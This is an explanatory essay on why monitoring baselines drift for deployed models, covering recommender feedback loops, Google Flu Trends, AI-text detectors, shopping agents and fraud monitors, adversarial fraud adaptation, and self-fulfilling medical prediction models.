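Researchers can observe exposure alone by using fake users whose interests are fixed. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts for 10 or 16 days. Each account had an assigned topic, and most also had a stance on it. A language model read the title, description and transcript of every video and decided whether the account should watch and like it or skip it. TikTok personalised the feed much more strongly for cooking, the neutral topic, than for flat-earth theories, vaccines or climate change. It also strongly personalised the US politics feeds, which drifted towards videos opposed to right-wing politics.

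Changing tastes cannot explain any of that drift, because the accounts had no tastes. Some of it may still have come from something other than the recommender. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may have contributed to the political drift, and a burst of new videos on one side would change the feed even if TikTok's algorithm stayed the same.

In 2025, Netflix tested the effect of routine updates to its recommender in an experiment with more than 8.5 million people. For 60 days, some subscribers stayed on a frozen version of the system while others received every update as usual. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), by Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, reports how far recommendations and viewing were concentrated on a few titles. Its index adds up the squares of the titles' shares, so 100 equally popular titles would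 score 0.01. The updates lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. People also watched 0.37% more.

This is compatible with the simulations, in which recommenders made people more alike, because Netflix compared a newer recommender with an older one, whereas Chaney and colleagues compared theirs with an ideal. An update can spread viewing more widely than its predecessor did and still leave people more alike than their tastes require. The two studies also measure different things, since total viewing can be spread over many titles even when pairs of similar users watch the same ones. An operator therefore cannot assume that a monitor's baseline will narrow after an update. On Netflix it widened a little, and the change in plays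 was small enough that ordinary turnover in the catalogue might well hide it.

Recommendations influence user behavior more on some services than on others. They drive about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, according to Aridor and colleagues. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, found a much weaker link between recommendations and clicks on a mobile news app, using six months of records from 2026. The day's recommendation list contained the article a user clicked on only 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for lists drawn from the same day's pool. Many readers arrived through headlines, category tabs or notifications instead. Among the 251 users with enough data on every measure, clicks were also more concentrated on a few categories than the recommendations were, so the lists do not account for all of the narrowing in what users read. The 11.3% figure is somewhat uncertain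 because the records do not show whether a recommendation came before or after a click on the same day.

### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, stopping for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a sample of 200,000 users. About 18.5% of the treated group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

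Late-night use in the treated group was 14.75% higher than in the control group that week. The platform then removed the boost, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected few clicks that could correct the mistake, and the reminders supplied those clicks. To test this, they split each category's viewing into its share of the feed and the share of its displayed videos that people watched. The feed changed for weeks after the campaign. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained the most, with games up by almost 4% of their earlier share, while books lost 2.4% of theirs.

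People also watched a larger fraction of what the system showed them, but this increase had no clear relation to celebrity content. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been largest in the categories related to them. Live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, gained no viewers. A general increase in enthusiasm for the app would probably have drawn more people to them too.

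The evidence suggests that what users were shown changed, though Luo and colleagues cannot fully rule out a change in taste. A higher watch rate could mean that the system had learned to pick better videos within each category, or that people had become more willing to watch anything. In a further test, the researchers expected the feed to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the support is weak because none of the differences is statistically significant.

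The campaign changed at most one in about 400 of a treated user's daily videos. Someone monitoring late-night use against a pre-campaign baseline would have kept getting alarms for weeks after the campaign ended. Comparing treated users with the control group might understate the change, because all users share parts of one recommender and the control group's feeds may have shifted too.

### Changes in what people want

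The evidence that recommenders change people's opinions is weaker than the evidence that they change what people see and watch. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the main design, people watched a political video and then chose the next from a list of four. Some participants got balanced lists, while others got lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched.

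The slanted lists changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their views about gun control or the minimum wage. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of susceptible people.

A longer experiment did find an effect on opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Within this group, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points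 less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither their party allegiance nor their hostility towards the other party detectably changed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and these users kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which continued to show them the activists' posts. Differences between the groups might also explain part of the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so anyone on the chronological feed had probably chosen to avoid it.

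If the asymmetry is real, the data under X's chronological feed would depend on whether users had previously been on the algorithmic feed. This would contradict an assumption of the basic theory but fit Brown and colleagues' version, which includes memory. In that case, an operator who withdraws a recommender could not assume that the baseline from before its launch applies again.

### Google Flu Trends

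The model that disturbs a baseline may be part of another product from the same company. Google Flu Trends estimated current flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Its makers designed it to predict the slower reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. In February 2013, the journal Nature reported that Google Flu Trends' estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's.

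Lazer and Kennedy (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that even three-week-old CDC figures estimated current flu levels better than Google Flu Trends did. Their follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, notes that the overestimate had already appeared in the previous season. It lists as likely causes a change to Google's search algorithm and the engineers' decision to leave past CDC reports and the usual seasonal pattern out of the model.

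Google's flu model treated certain searches as a sign of illness, but what people search for also depends on what the search page offers them. If Google starts suggesting flu-related searches to anyone who types "fever", more people will run those searches even if no more of them are ill. The model would then overestimate flu cases, although its code hadn't changed.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. The follow-up's main evidence is that one week's error helped to predict the next and that the errors varied with the season. A lasting change to the search page could produce this pattern, but so could alarming news coverage that sends healthy people to look up symptoms. To separate the two, someone would have to compare users who had the new search features with similar users who did not. The follow-up says only that the problems were likely due "at least in part" to the search changes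 and the modelling choices together.

Whatever caused the errors, Lazer and Kennedy report that Google could have improved the estimates substantially by combining them with delayed CDC data and regularly recalibrating the model. For example, if the model had estimated 6% for a week in which the CDC later reported 3%, Google could have halved the current estimate. This crude correction would work until the search page changed again. It is possible only because the CDC's figures do not depend on Google searches. The operator of a recommender rarely has a comparable record of what people want.

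### Writing, detectors and the load on moderators

AI systems run by others can also shift a monitor's baseline. For the monitor's operator, this counts as intrinsic drift, so stopping or retraining the operator's own model would not reverse it. For example, a detector of AI-written text uses human prose as its baseline, and people's prose may change once they read chatbot text every day.

Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Suppose chatbots write a fifth of all abstracts and use such a word in one abstract in 20, while human authors use it in one in 1,000. An abstract that contains the word then has a 93% chance of being written by a chatbot. If human authors pick up the word and use it in one abstract in 100, the chance falls to 56%. A detector that relies on the old frequencies would then wrongly flag many more human authors, even though chatbots write as before.

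Words that chatbots favor may become more common in published text because people are adopting them or because people are pasting in more chatbot output. The baseline for human writing is out of date only in the first case, and word counts alone can't distinguish the two. Unscripted speech is better evidence of adoption, because speakers with no text to read from have to come up with the words themselves.

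A new baseline of human writing is hard to collect. Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly human, but it may no longer represent how people write. Recent text is current but includes undisclosed chatbot writing. Suppose chatbots wrote 10% of a supposedly human collection, and every chatbot text scores higher than every human one. If the operator sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of the collection, the detector will miss nine in ten of the chatbot texts.

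AI writing can overwhelm a screening process even if nobody tries to detect it. CERN Courier (2026) reports a growing number of AI-generated submissions at arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review. If monthly submissions to such a server doubled from 20,000 to 40,000, a check that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable papers would produce around 400 false alarms instead of 200. A chart of the false-alarm rate wouldn't show the change, but moderators would have twice as many flagged papers to read.

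The rules a server adopts to cope then change what it receives. Singh (2025) reports that in October 2025 arXiv began requiring proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for review articles and position papers in computer science. According to CERN Courier, authors who submit unchecked AI output also risk a one-year suspension if the evidence is beyond dispute, such as citations to papers that do not exist. A comparison of submissions from early 2025 and late 2026 would therefore mix changes in how people write with changes in what arXiv accepts.

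SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. Anyone who used those months as a baseline would have mistaken the return of ordinary papers about AI for drift.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent is an AI program that finds and buys things on a person's behalf. It can look to a shop's fraud monitor much like the bots that criminals use to test stolen cards or buy up scarce goods. It may move through pages faster than a person could, go straight to the product, and connect from a data centre. These signals were useful for detecting fraud as long as few honest customers used software to shop for them.

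Suppose a shop's monitor flags 90% of automated visits. If every 100,000 visits include 1,000 from hostile bots and 100 from honest agents, the monitor flags 900 bots and 90 agents, so about 91% of its alarms on automated visits are correct. If the number of honest agents rises to 3,000, the monitor flags 2,700 agents along with the same 900 bots, and only 25% of those alarms are correct, even though the bots and the detection rate haven't changed. If the shop blocks every flagged visit, it also loses the purchases that would have shown most of the agents to be honest.

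Raising the threshold does not help much if agents and bots behave alike. A more promising remedy is for agents to identify themselves with a digital signature, as in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the shop uses the public key to check that the request came from that company's agent and that nobody altered it. Each signed request also includes the time and a number that the agent uses only once, which stops a thief from resending a copied request.

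Signatures let a shop keep separate baselines for people, recognised agents and unidentified software, so growth in one group does not distort the threshold for another. They do not show that the customer is honest, because a thief can give a stolen card to a genuine agent. The agent then does the typing and browsing, so the shop can no longer compare them with the cardholder's usual habits.

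## How fraudsters change in response to a detector

Fraudsters change what they do because a detector is stopping them. By contrast, few people who use a recommender are trying to defeat it, and an honest shopping agent only happens to look like a hostile bot. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) call the change that fraudsters cause adversarial drift and say it has three features: only the malicious cases change, how they change depends on the deployed classifier, and the attackers are trying to defeat that classifier.

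Resetting a detector's threshold on a new baseline of honest cases doesn't help if only the malicious cases change. One bank's detection rate fell from about 75% to 37% as fraudsters learned to look more ordinary. If its honest customers hadn't changed as well, the bank would have got the same threshold from a new month of honest payments and missed the same fraud.

Fraudsters adapt to the particular classifier a bank uses, so two banks with the same customers and the same criminals can see different drift, and fraudsters adapt again when a bank replaces its model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that learning methods for drifting data let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, found much the same gap, as most work on drift detection still assumed that no attacker was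 involved.

Fraudsters' responses to a detector are only one reason fraud data change. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) draws on experience at the travel site Booking.com, where fraudsters modify a blocked attack until it succeeds, while genuine customers' behavior changes with the seasons and with every redesign of the site. Updates to other models also change the data. If a company improves the fraud check at login, a different mix of fraudsters reaches the payment page, and the payment model's data drift although nobody has changed tactics.

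### When changing tactics pays

Dalvi and colleagues treat detection as a game. The detector scores each case and blocks those above a threshold. The adversary looks for the changes that would get a blocked case through with the least loss to itself, and makes them only if success is worth more than that loss. A spammer, for example, will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

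Suppose a stolen card number earns a fraudster £130 if the payment goes through and nothing if the detector blocks it. The detector blocks 90% of payments made with the current tactic, so the average attempt earns £13. It would block only 20% of payments made with a new tactic, but the goods are harder to resell, so each success earns £100 and the average attempt £80. Switching is profitable if it adds less than £67 to the cost of each attempt. If it instead requires a single outlay of £5,000, the fraudster recovers the money after 75 attempts, which makes switching worthwhile for a ring with thousands of stolen cards but not for a thief with three.

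If the detector blocked only half of the payments made with the current tactic, the average attempt would earn £65. Switching would then gain £15 per attempt, and fraudsters would need 334 attempts to recover the outlay. A stronger detector therefore gives them more reason to adapt. Its detection rate is also highest just after launch, when fraudsters are still using tactics they chose with the old model in mind, so the rate measured in those weeks is a poor baseline.

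The original game makes the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the analysis mostly covers one move by each. Dalvi and colleagues report that a spam filter designed with the adversary in mind sometimes did far better than a standard one, but the adversary in their experiments behaved as their model assumed.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to people who are not criminals. A Jury publishes a classifier, and a Contestant sees it and may alter their features before being classified. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, and altering features reduces this payoff. A Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will therefore alter their features if doing so gets them accepted and reduces the payoff by less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and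 it chooses the classifier knowing how they will respond.

"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start buying books to get their children in. Suppose admission is worth 2 to a family and each book costs 0.04, so a family will buy up to 49 books to get in. The school wants children from homes that originally had at least 100. If it sets the bar at 100, every family that started with 51 or more can get in. Raising the bar to 149 admits exactly the children it wanted, because families that started with 100 books can just reach it and those with 99 cannot.

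A monitor would still raise an alarm even though every decision is correct, because the data look badly distorted compared with a baseline from before the announcement. Under the higher bar, no family has between 100 and 148 books, and many have exactly 149. Qualified families bear the cost, because they have to buy up to 49 books that nobody will read.

Hardt and colleagues find efficient ways to choose such a rule when the cost of a change has a fairly simple form, and prove that for general costs even finding a good approximation is computationally hard. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. They argue that keeping the rule secret is not a robust alternative, because it may leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions.

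It is unclear how closely real fraudsters behave like these players. Tax and colleagues say little is known about how fraudsters respond to detection. They note that fraudsters can influence a model's inputs only through their actions on the site, which limits how the data can change. They also say the resulting drift is usually gradual, because fraudsters do more of what works and less of what fails. In the theory, by contrast, everyone who can profit from a change makes it at once.

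### Old tactics that come back

Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters also occasionally retry tactics they had given up, to check whether the system still catches them. This is recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern returns.

The usual advice to train on recent data is risky, because fraudsters may have abandoned a tactic only because the detector was blocking it. Suppose a bank retrains its model every month on the last 90 days of payments, and fraudsters gave up a tactic four months ago. The training data contain no fraud of that kind, only the honest payments that resemble it, so the new model learns to treat such payments as safe. The fraudsters return to the tactic once a test payment gets through. If they make 200 payments a week at £130 each, and six weeks pass before customers' reports reach the training data, the bank loses £156,000 before it can retrain the model to detect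 the tactic again.

The same reasoning applies to rules that investigators write by hand. When a rule has caught nothing for six months, investigators can't tell from its alarm record whether it is obsolete or is deterring fraudsters from using the tactic it detects.

A bank can reduce the risk by keeping confirmed fraud cases longer than other data and testing each new model on that archive before launch. But if every old case in the training data is fraudulent, the model may learn to recognise old records instead of fraud, perhaps from a field that the bank has since changed. The archive therefore needs legitimate payments from the same months. It also contains only tactics that someone has already caught. Tax and colleagues point to anomaly detection for new tactics, because it looks for unusual cases without using labels, but they warn that every change to the site can cause a burst of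 false alarms.

### Where card fraud went after chip cards

The best-documented shift in fraud followed the introduction of chip cards, which are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. The United States adopted them late but quickly. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports figures from the Federal Reserve's survey of card networks.

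| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit-card fraud | $3.05bn | $2.62bn |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, and remote fraud, most of it online, rose by $1.17 billion. Some of that rise would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more. The survey's fraud totals and rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%, which would have added around $0.4 billion in fraud at an unchanged fraud rate. The remaining rise of about $0.8 billion is close to the fall in in-person fraud.

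We would expect this match if criminals had moved online, but it could be a coincidence. Gerdes and colleagues caution against inferring much from two years of data. The survey does not follow individual criminals, and a large theft of card numbers in 2016 would also have raised remote fraud.

The figures also leave out attempts that banks refused, so a better defence can change the mix of recorded fraud even if fraudsters don't react. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts in shops and 1,000 online, and banks stop half of each, leaving 500 recorded frauds in each place. If chips raise the share stopped in shops to 80%, recorded fraud there falls to 200, and the online share of the total rises from 50% to 71% with no change in what the criminals do. A rise in the amount of online fraud, as in the American figures, is therefore better evidence of displacement than a rise in its share.

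In Britain, losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which gives these figures, credits the spread of chip technology. Over the same period, remote purchase fraud rose from 1.44 million cases to 3.20 million. Fraudsters switching from counterfeiting can explain little of that increase, since counterfeit cases fell by only about 90,000, equal to a twentieth of the rise.

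The average loss per remote case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. Total remote losses barely changed, from £432 million to £424 million, so comparing only the totals would miss the rise in cases. UK Finance attributes the smaller average loss to stronger checks on online payments, such as one-time passcodes, and says that criminals have responded by tricking customers into giving the codes away.

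The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, describes a similar pattern. Strong customer authentication, a legal requirement for extra proof of the payer's identity, has helped reduce the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent. Newer fraud often targets exempt payments or manipulates the payer into approving a payment. Card fraud is 17 times higher when the recipient is outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the extra proof. Fraudsters moving to these payments could explain the gap, but payments abroad may have been riskier to begin with.

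All of these figures concern security measures that applied to whole countries, so they are weak evidence of how fraudsters respond to one company's statistical model. Measuring that would require comparing similar payments with and without the model. Adaptation may also matter less than people assume. The payments company Stripe found that it was not the main cause of one fraud model's decline, as a later section explains.

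### Fraud that looks like ordinary traffic

Operators often compare inputs because labels arrive late and checking cases by hand is slow. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling 0.01% of a day's web traffic, from a stream of more than a million records, would take analysts eight hours of continuous work.

Because fraud is rare, a comparison of inputs can miss even a complete change of tactics. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a week, of which 100 are fraudulent. All the fraud falls in a group of 1,000 payments that the model flags as risky and blocks. The fraudsters then change tactics, and their payments join the other 99,000. The risky group shrinks from 1% of payments to 0.9%, which gives a population stability index of about 0.0001, a thousandth of the level that banks usually treat as worth attention. The model now catches none of the fraud and still blocks 900 honest payments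 a week.

Counting cases near the model's threshold is more sensitive. If fraudsters make the smallest change that works, as Dalvi and colleagues assume, their payments will score just below it. Suppose about 200 honest payments a week normally score in that narrow band. Another 100 would be hard to miss, because chance alone would seldom move the count by more than 30. Sethi and Kantardzic had earlier developed a monitor of this kind, which tracks how many cases fall where the classifier is least certain. It raised fewer false alarms than a comparison of all the inputs. But they warn that it was not built with an adversary in mind, and it would miss fraudsters who changed more than they had to.

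*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how much monitors can detect before any labels arrive. It used 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov divided them into six 30-day windows, trained a simple model on the first and monitored it on the other five. Three monitors tracked the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty. A formula combined their readings with the age and completeness of the available labels into one number between 0 and 1, meant to show whether the evidence was still good enough to rely on.

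Solozobov then made three altered versions of the data. The first had random noise added to three inputs, and the second had added noise and some changed labels. For the third, Solozobov left the inputs the same but relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until recorded fraud in the final window was only 0.2%. A change counted as detected if the combined number was at least 0.05 lower than for the unaltered data in the same window.

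| Change to the data | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and labels | 5 of 5 |
| Labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the final window of the labels-only test, the combined number was 0.294, the same as for the unaltered data, but a version calculated with the true labels had fallen to 0.008.

The 0% detection rate was inevitable because all three monitors use only the inputs and the model's outputs, and changing the labels affects neither. The test therefore illustrates a logical limit and does not show how often real fraud goes undetected. Relabelling is also a crude way to simulate adaptation. It makes fraud disappear from the records, whereas real fraudsters switch to other methods and may leave some trace in the inputs when they do.

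The two perfect results are less impressive than they look, because Solozobov could compare each altered window with an unaltered copy, which no operator has. Even without alteration, the combined number fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows, mainly because the labels were getting older and less complete. An operator would therefore have seen a decline whether or not the data had been altered. The study also used a single dataset and tested only three of the seven kinds of monitor it proposes. Solozobov expects one of the untested kinds, which tracks disagreement between different models, to do best against adversaries.

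The design of a detector affects how much evidence fraudsters leave when they evade it. A model that uses every informative feature is harder to evade, but fraudsters who succeed will look honest on all of those features, so retraining on the same ones cannot separate them from honest users again. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore recommend accepting slightly easier evasion if it keeps later drift detectable. Their system follows this principle, and in tests with simulated attacks it detected the drift and recovered from it using labels for fewer than 6% of cases on average.

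A bank could apply the idea by leaving some useful features out of the model that blocks payments and using them only for monitoring. Fraudsters learn from what the bank blocks, so they would get no feedback about those features. The advantage would fade if the bank began blocking payments in response to the monitor's alarms, because those decisions would reveal the features.

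## How acting on predictions hides the outcomes a monitor needs

A bank that blocks a payment usually doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent, and a hospital that gives a high-risk patient a follow-up appointment never finds out what would have happened without one. Losing the outcome that would have occurred if nobody had acted on the prediction is called outcome censoring. It distorts any monitor that compares predictions with recorded outcomes, even if no customer, fraudster or patient adapts to the model.

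Suppose a bank receives 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model blocks 900 of the frauds along with 600 honest payments. The only frauds among the completed payments are the 100 that the model missed, so its detection rate on those records is zero, although it caught 90% of the fraud. If the bank instead counts every blocked payment as fraud, the 600 honest payments count as correct blocks and the detection rate appears to be 94%.

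### When treatment works

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as high-risk, and 40 of them would return within 30 days without a follow-up appointment. The model's precision, the share of its flags that prove correct, is 40%. Clinicians book appointments for 80 of the 100, and an appointment halves a patient's risk. Of the 32 patients with appointments who would otherwise have returned, 16 still do, as do 8 of the 20 patients without appointments. Measured precision is now 24%, although neither the model nor the group of patients has changed.

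A monitor with a baseline of 40% would probably raise an alarm in the first month. With 100 flagged patients, the standard deviation due to chance is about 5 percentage points, so 24% is more than three standard deviations below the baseline.

Among patients predicted to be safe, the bias is in the opposite direction. Suppose the model marks 900 patients as low-risk, and 90 of them would return to hospital if untreated. Clinicians overrule the model for 100 who look frail. Of these, 40 would have returned, but the appointments prevent 20 of those returns. Only 70 of the 900 patients now return, so the share of low-risk predictions that prove correct rises from 90% to about 92%. The model looks more accurate because clinicians corrected some of its mistakes. Feng and colleagues warn that such biases can both cause false alarms and make real deterioration harder to detect.

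The 24% figure would be an unreliable new baseline because it depends on how many appointments the hospital books. Suppose the model later deteriorates, so that only 30 of every 100 flagged patients would return if untreated. In the same month, a staff shortage cuts the number of appointments from 80 to 40. The number who return is again 24, so the monitor doesn't detect the deterioration.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) argues that the more a model and the resulting treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In the example, measured precision would fall to 16% if an appointment prevented three quarters of returns instead of half. An operator who ranked hospitals by their models' measured accuracy could therefore place the hospital with the best follow-up care last.

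In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model seems to be getting less accurate, treatment may be preventing the outcomes the model predicted. But a model that really had deteriorated could produce the same pattern. To find what the model's precision would have been without treatment, the hospital would need untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Such patients can be hard to find, because clinicians usually have a reason for choosing whom to treat.

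### Retraining on treated patients

Operators often retrain a model when its accuracy falls, but Lenert and colleagues warn that this is not always the best response. In the example, a model retrained on outcomes from after the launch would predict a 24% risk for patients of this kind. If the hospital books appointments only for patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, these patients would no longer get them, and 40% would return. The next model, trained on those outcomes, would flag such patients again. Patients with the same underlying risk would therefore get appointments after one update and lose them after the next.

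The predictions can also settle. Suppose the hospital has no cutoff, and clinicians give more care to patients with higher scores, so that a predicted risk of $s$ reduces the patient's real risk by a fraction $s$. A patient with an untreated risk of 40% then has a real risk of

$$0.4\,(1-s).$$

The original model predicts a 40% risk, and the care prompted by that prediction lowers the risk to 24%. Successive retrained models predict 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, approaching 28.6%. At that point the predictions match the recorded outcomes, so a monitor that compares the two finds no discrepancy. But 28.6% is the risk with the care that the prediction prompts. A clinician who mistakes it for the risk without care may decide that the patient doesn't need the appointment.

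*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2021) analyses "naive" updating, in which the operator replaces a score without allowing for the interventions it prompted. It shows that successive scores can either oscillate or settle at a point where they predict outcomes as changed by the interventions they prompt. A score that settles this way is performatively stable, and it shows why stability is a poor test of whether a medical score is safe to use.

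One remedy is to predict the outcome under each treatment separately. In the appointment example, the model would estimate a patient's risk as 40% without an appointment and 20% with one, and retraining would not have to mix the two. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally learn from randomised trials. Without a trial, the analyst has to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' choice and the outcome. If clinicians give appointments to patients who look frail, but nobody records frailty, the model will underestimate how much an appointment helps.

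### When false alarms become labels

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient whom a model expects to die. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, point out that if the patient would have survived with treatment, the model's error becomes a label that the next model learns from. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't create a false label in this scenario, because a patient who would have died despite treatment still dies. The label errors therefore all overstate the risk of death.

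Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a survivor, they changed the label to death. They then updated the model on the altered records and reset its cutoff, aiming to flag 20% of patients recorded as survivors. They measured the real false positive rate on separate patients with unaltered labels.

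That rate kept rising as they updated a simple model, while its AUC stayed about the same. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but more survivors scored above the cutoff. A monitor that tracked only the AUC would have missed the increase.

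A monitor that used the altered labels could show the model improving. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die under normal care, and the model flags 60 of them along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. Its precision is 25%. If all 180 die because they lose treatment, precision rises to 100%, and the share of deaths it flagged rises from 60% to 86%.

Adam and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, and a hospital would notice if its death rate nearly tripled. But if only 9 of the 180 died, precision would rise from 25% to 29%, which would look like a modest success. The researchers propose testing for a rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted. In this milder case, that share would rise from 60% to 63%, which could easily be due to chance when each period has only about 100 deaths. A model that had really improved could also trigger the test.

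In the simulation, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the earliest records when the labels were correct, because medicine and patients had changed, but the old model did better when false alarms altered the labels. Retraining on the past year alone, which earlier research had recommended for data from this hospital, was one of the worst options. The damage was smaller if clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. Retraining without any patient the model had predicted would die also helped, and worked almost as well as removing only the false labels.

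In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) extended the simulations to neural networks and to data on income and credit risk. On the income data, updating more often did more harm when the model learned only from a sliding window of recent cases, but made no significant difference when it kept all its past data. Larger networks deteriorated faster when the initial false positive rate was high, because they could fit more of the false labels. None of the methods the researchers tried for finding those labels beat chance on the credit data.

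They also point out that a silent trial cannot reveal the problem. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its predictions from clinicians, so nobody acts on the predictions and they don't affect the labels. The trial therefore gives a good baseline for the model's accuracy, but the conditions it was measured under end when clinicians start to see the predictions.

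### Accurate models that harm patients

Even without retraining, a model can do harm and still pass its accuracy checks. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

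Suppose 50 patients have slow-growing tumours and 50 have fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. Before the model, everyone had radiotherapy and 50 of the 100 survived. Afterwards, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it, and only 40 survive. The model's AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the gap between the two groups' survival rates has widened.

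What a change in AUC means therefore depends on whom the model selects for treatment and what happened before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | None | Harm | Benefit |
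| Those at high risk | All | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with good prospects | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with good prospects | All | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row of the table. The follow-up appointments are closer to the top row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign. An operator who withdrew a model because its AUC had fallen might be ending a programme that kept people out of hospital. The table is hard to apply to most hospitals because they usually treated some patients before they adopted the model, and other things change at the same time.

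Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine calibration, here meaning whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then deployment either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom it has no effect. Given enough patients, a monitor that compares predicted with observed risk should therefore raise an alarm after the launch of any model that changes patients' outcomes.

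The direction of the error is more informative than the alarm. In the readmission example, the model predicts that 40% of flagged patients will return, but only 24% do. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. If nothing else has changed, the first gap is evidence that acting on the predictions helped patients, and the second is evidence that it harmed them.

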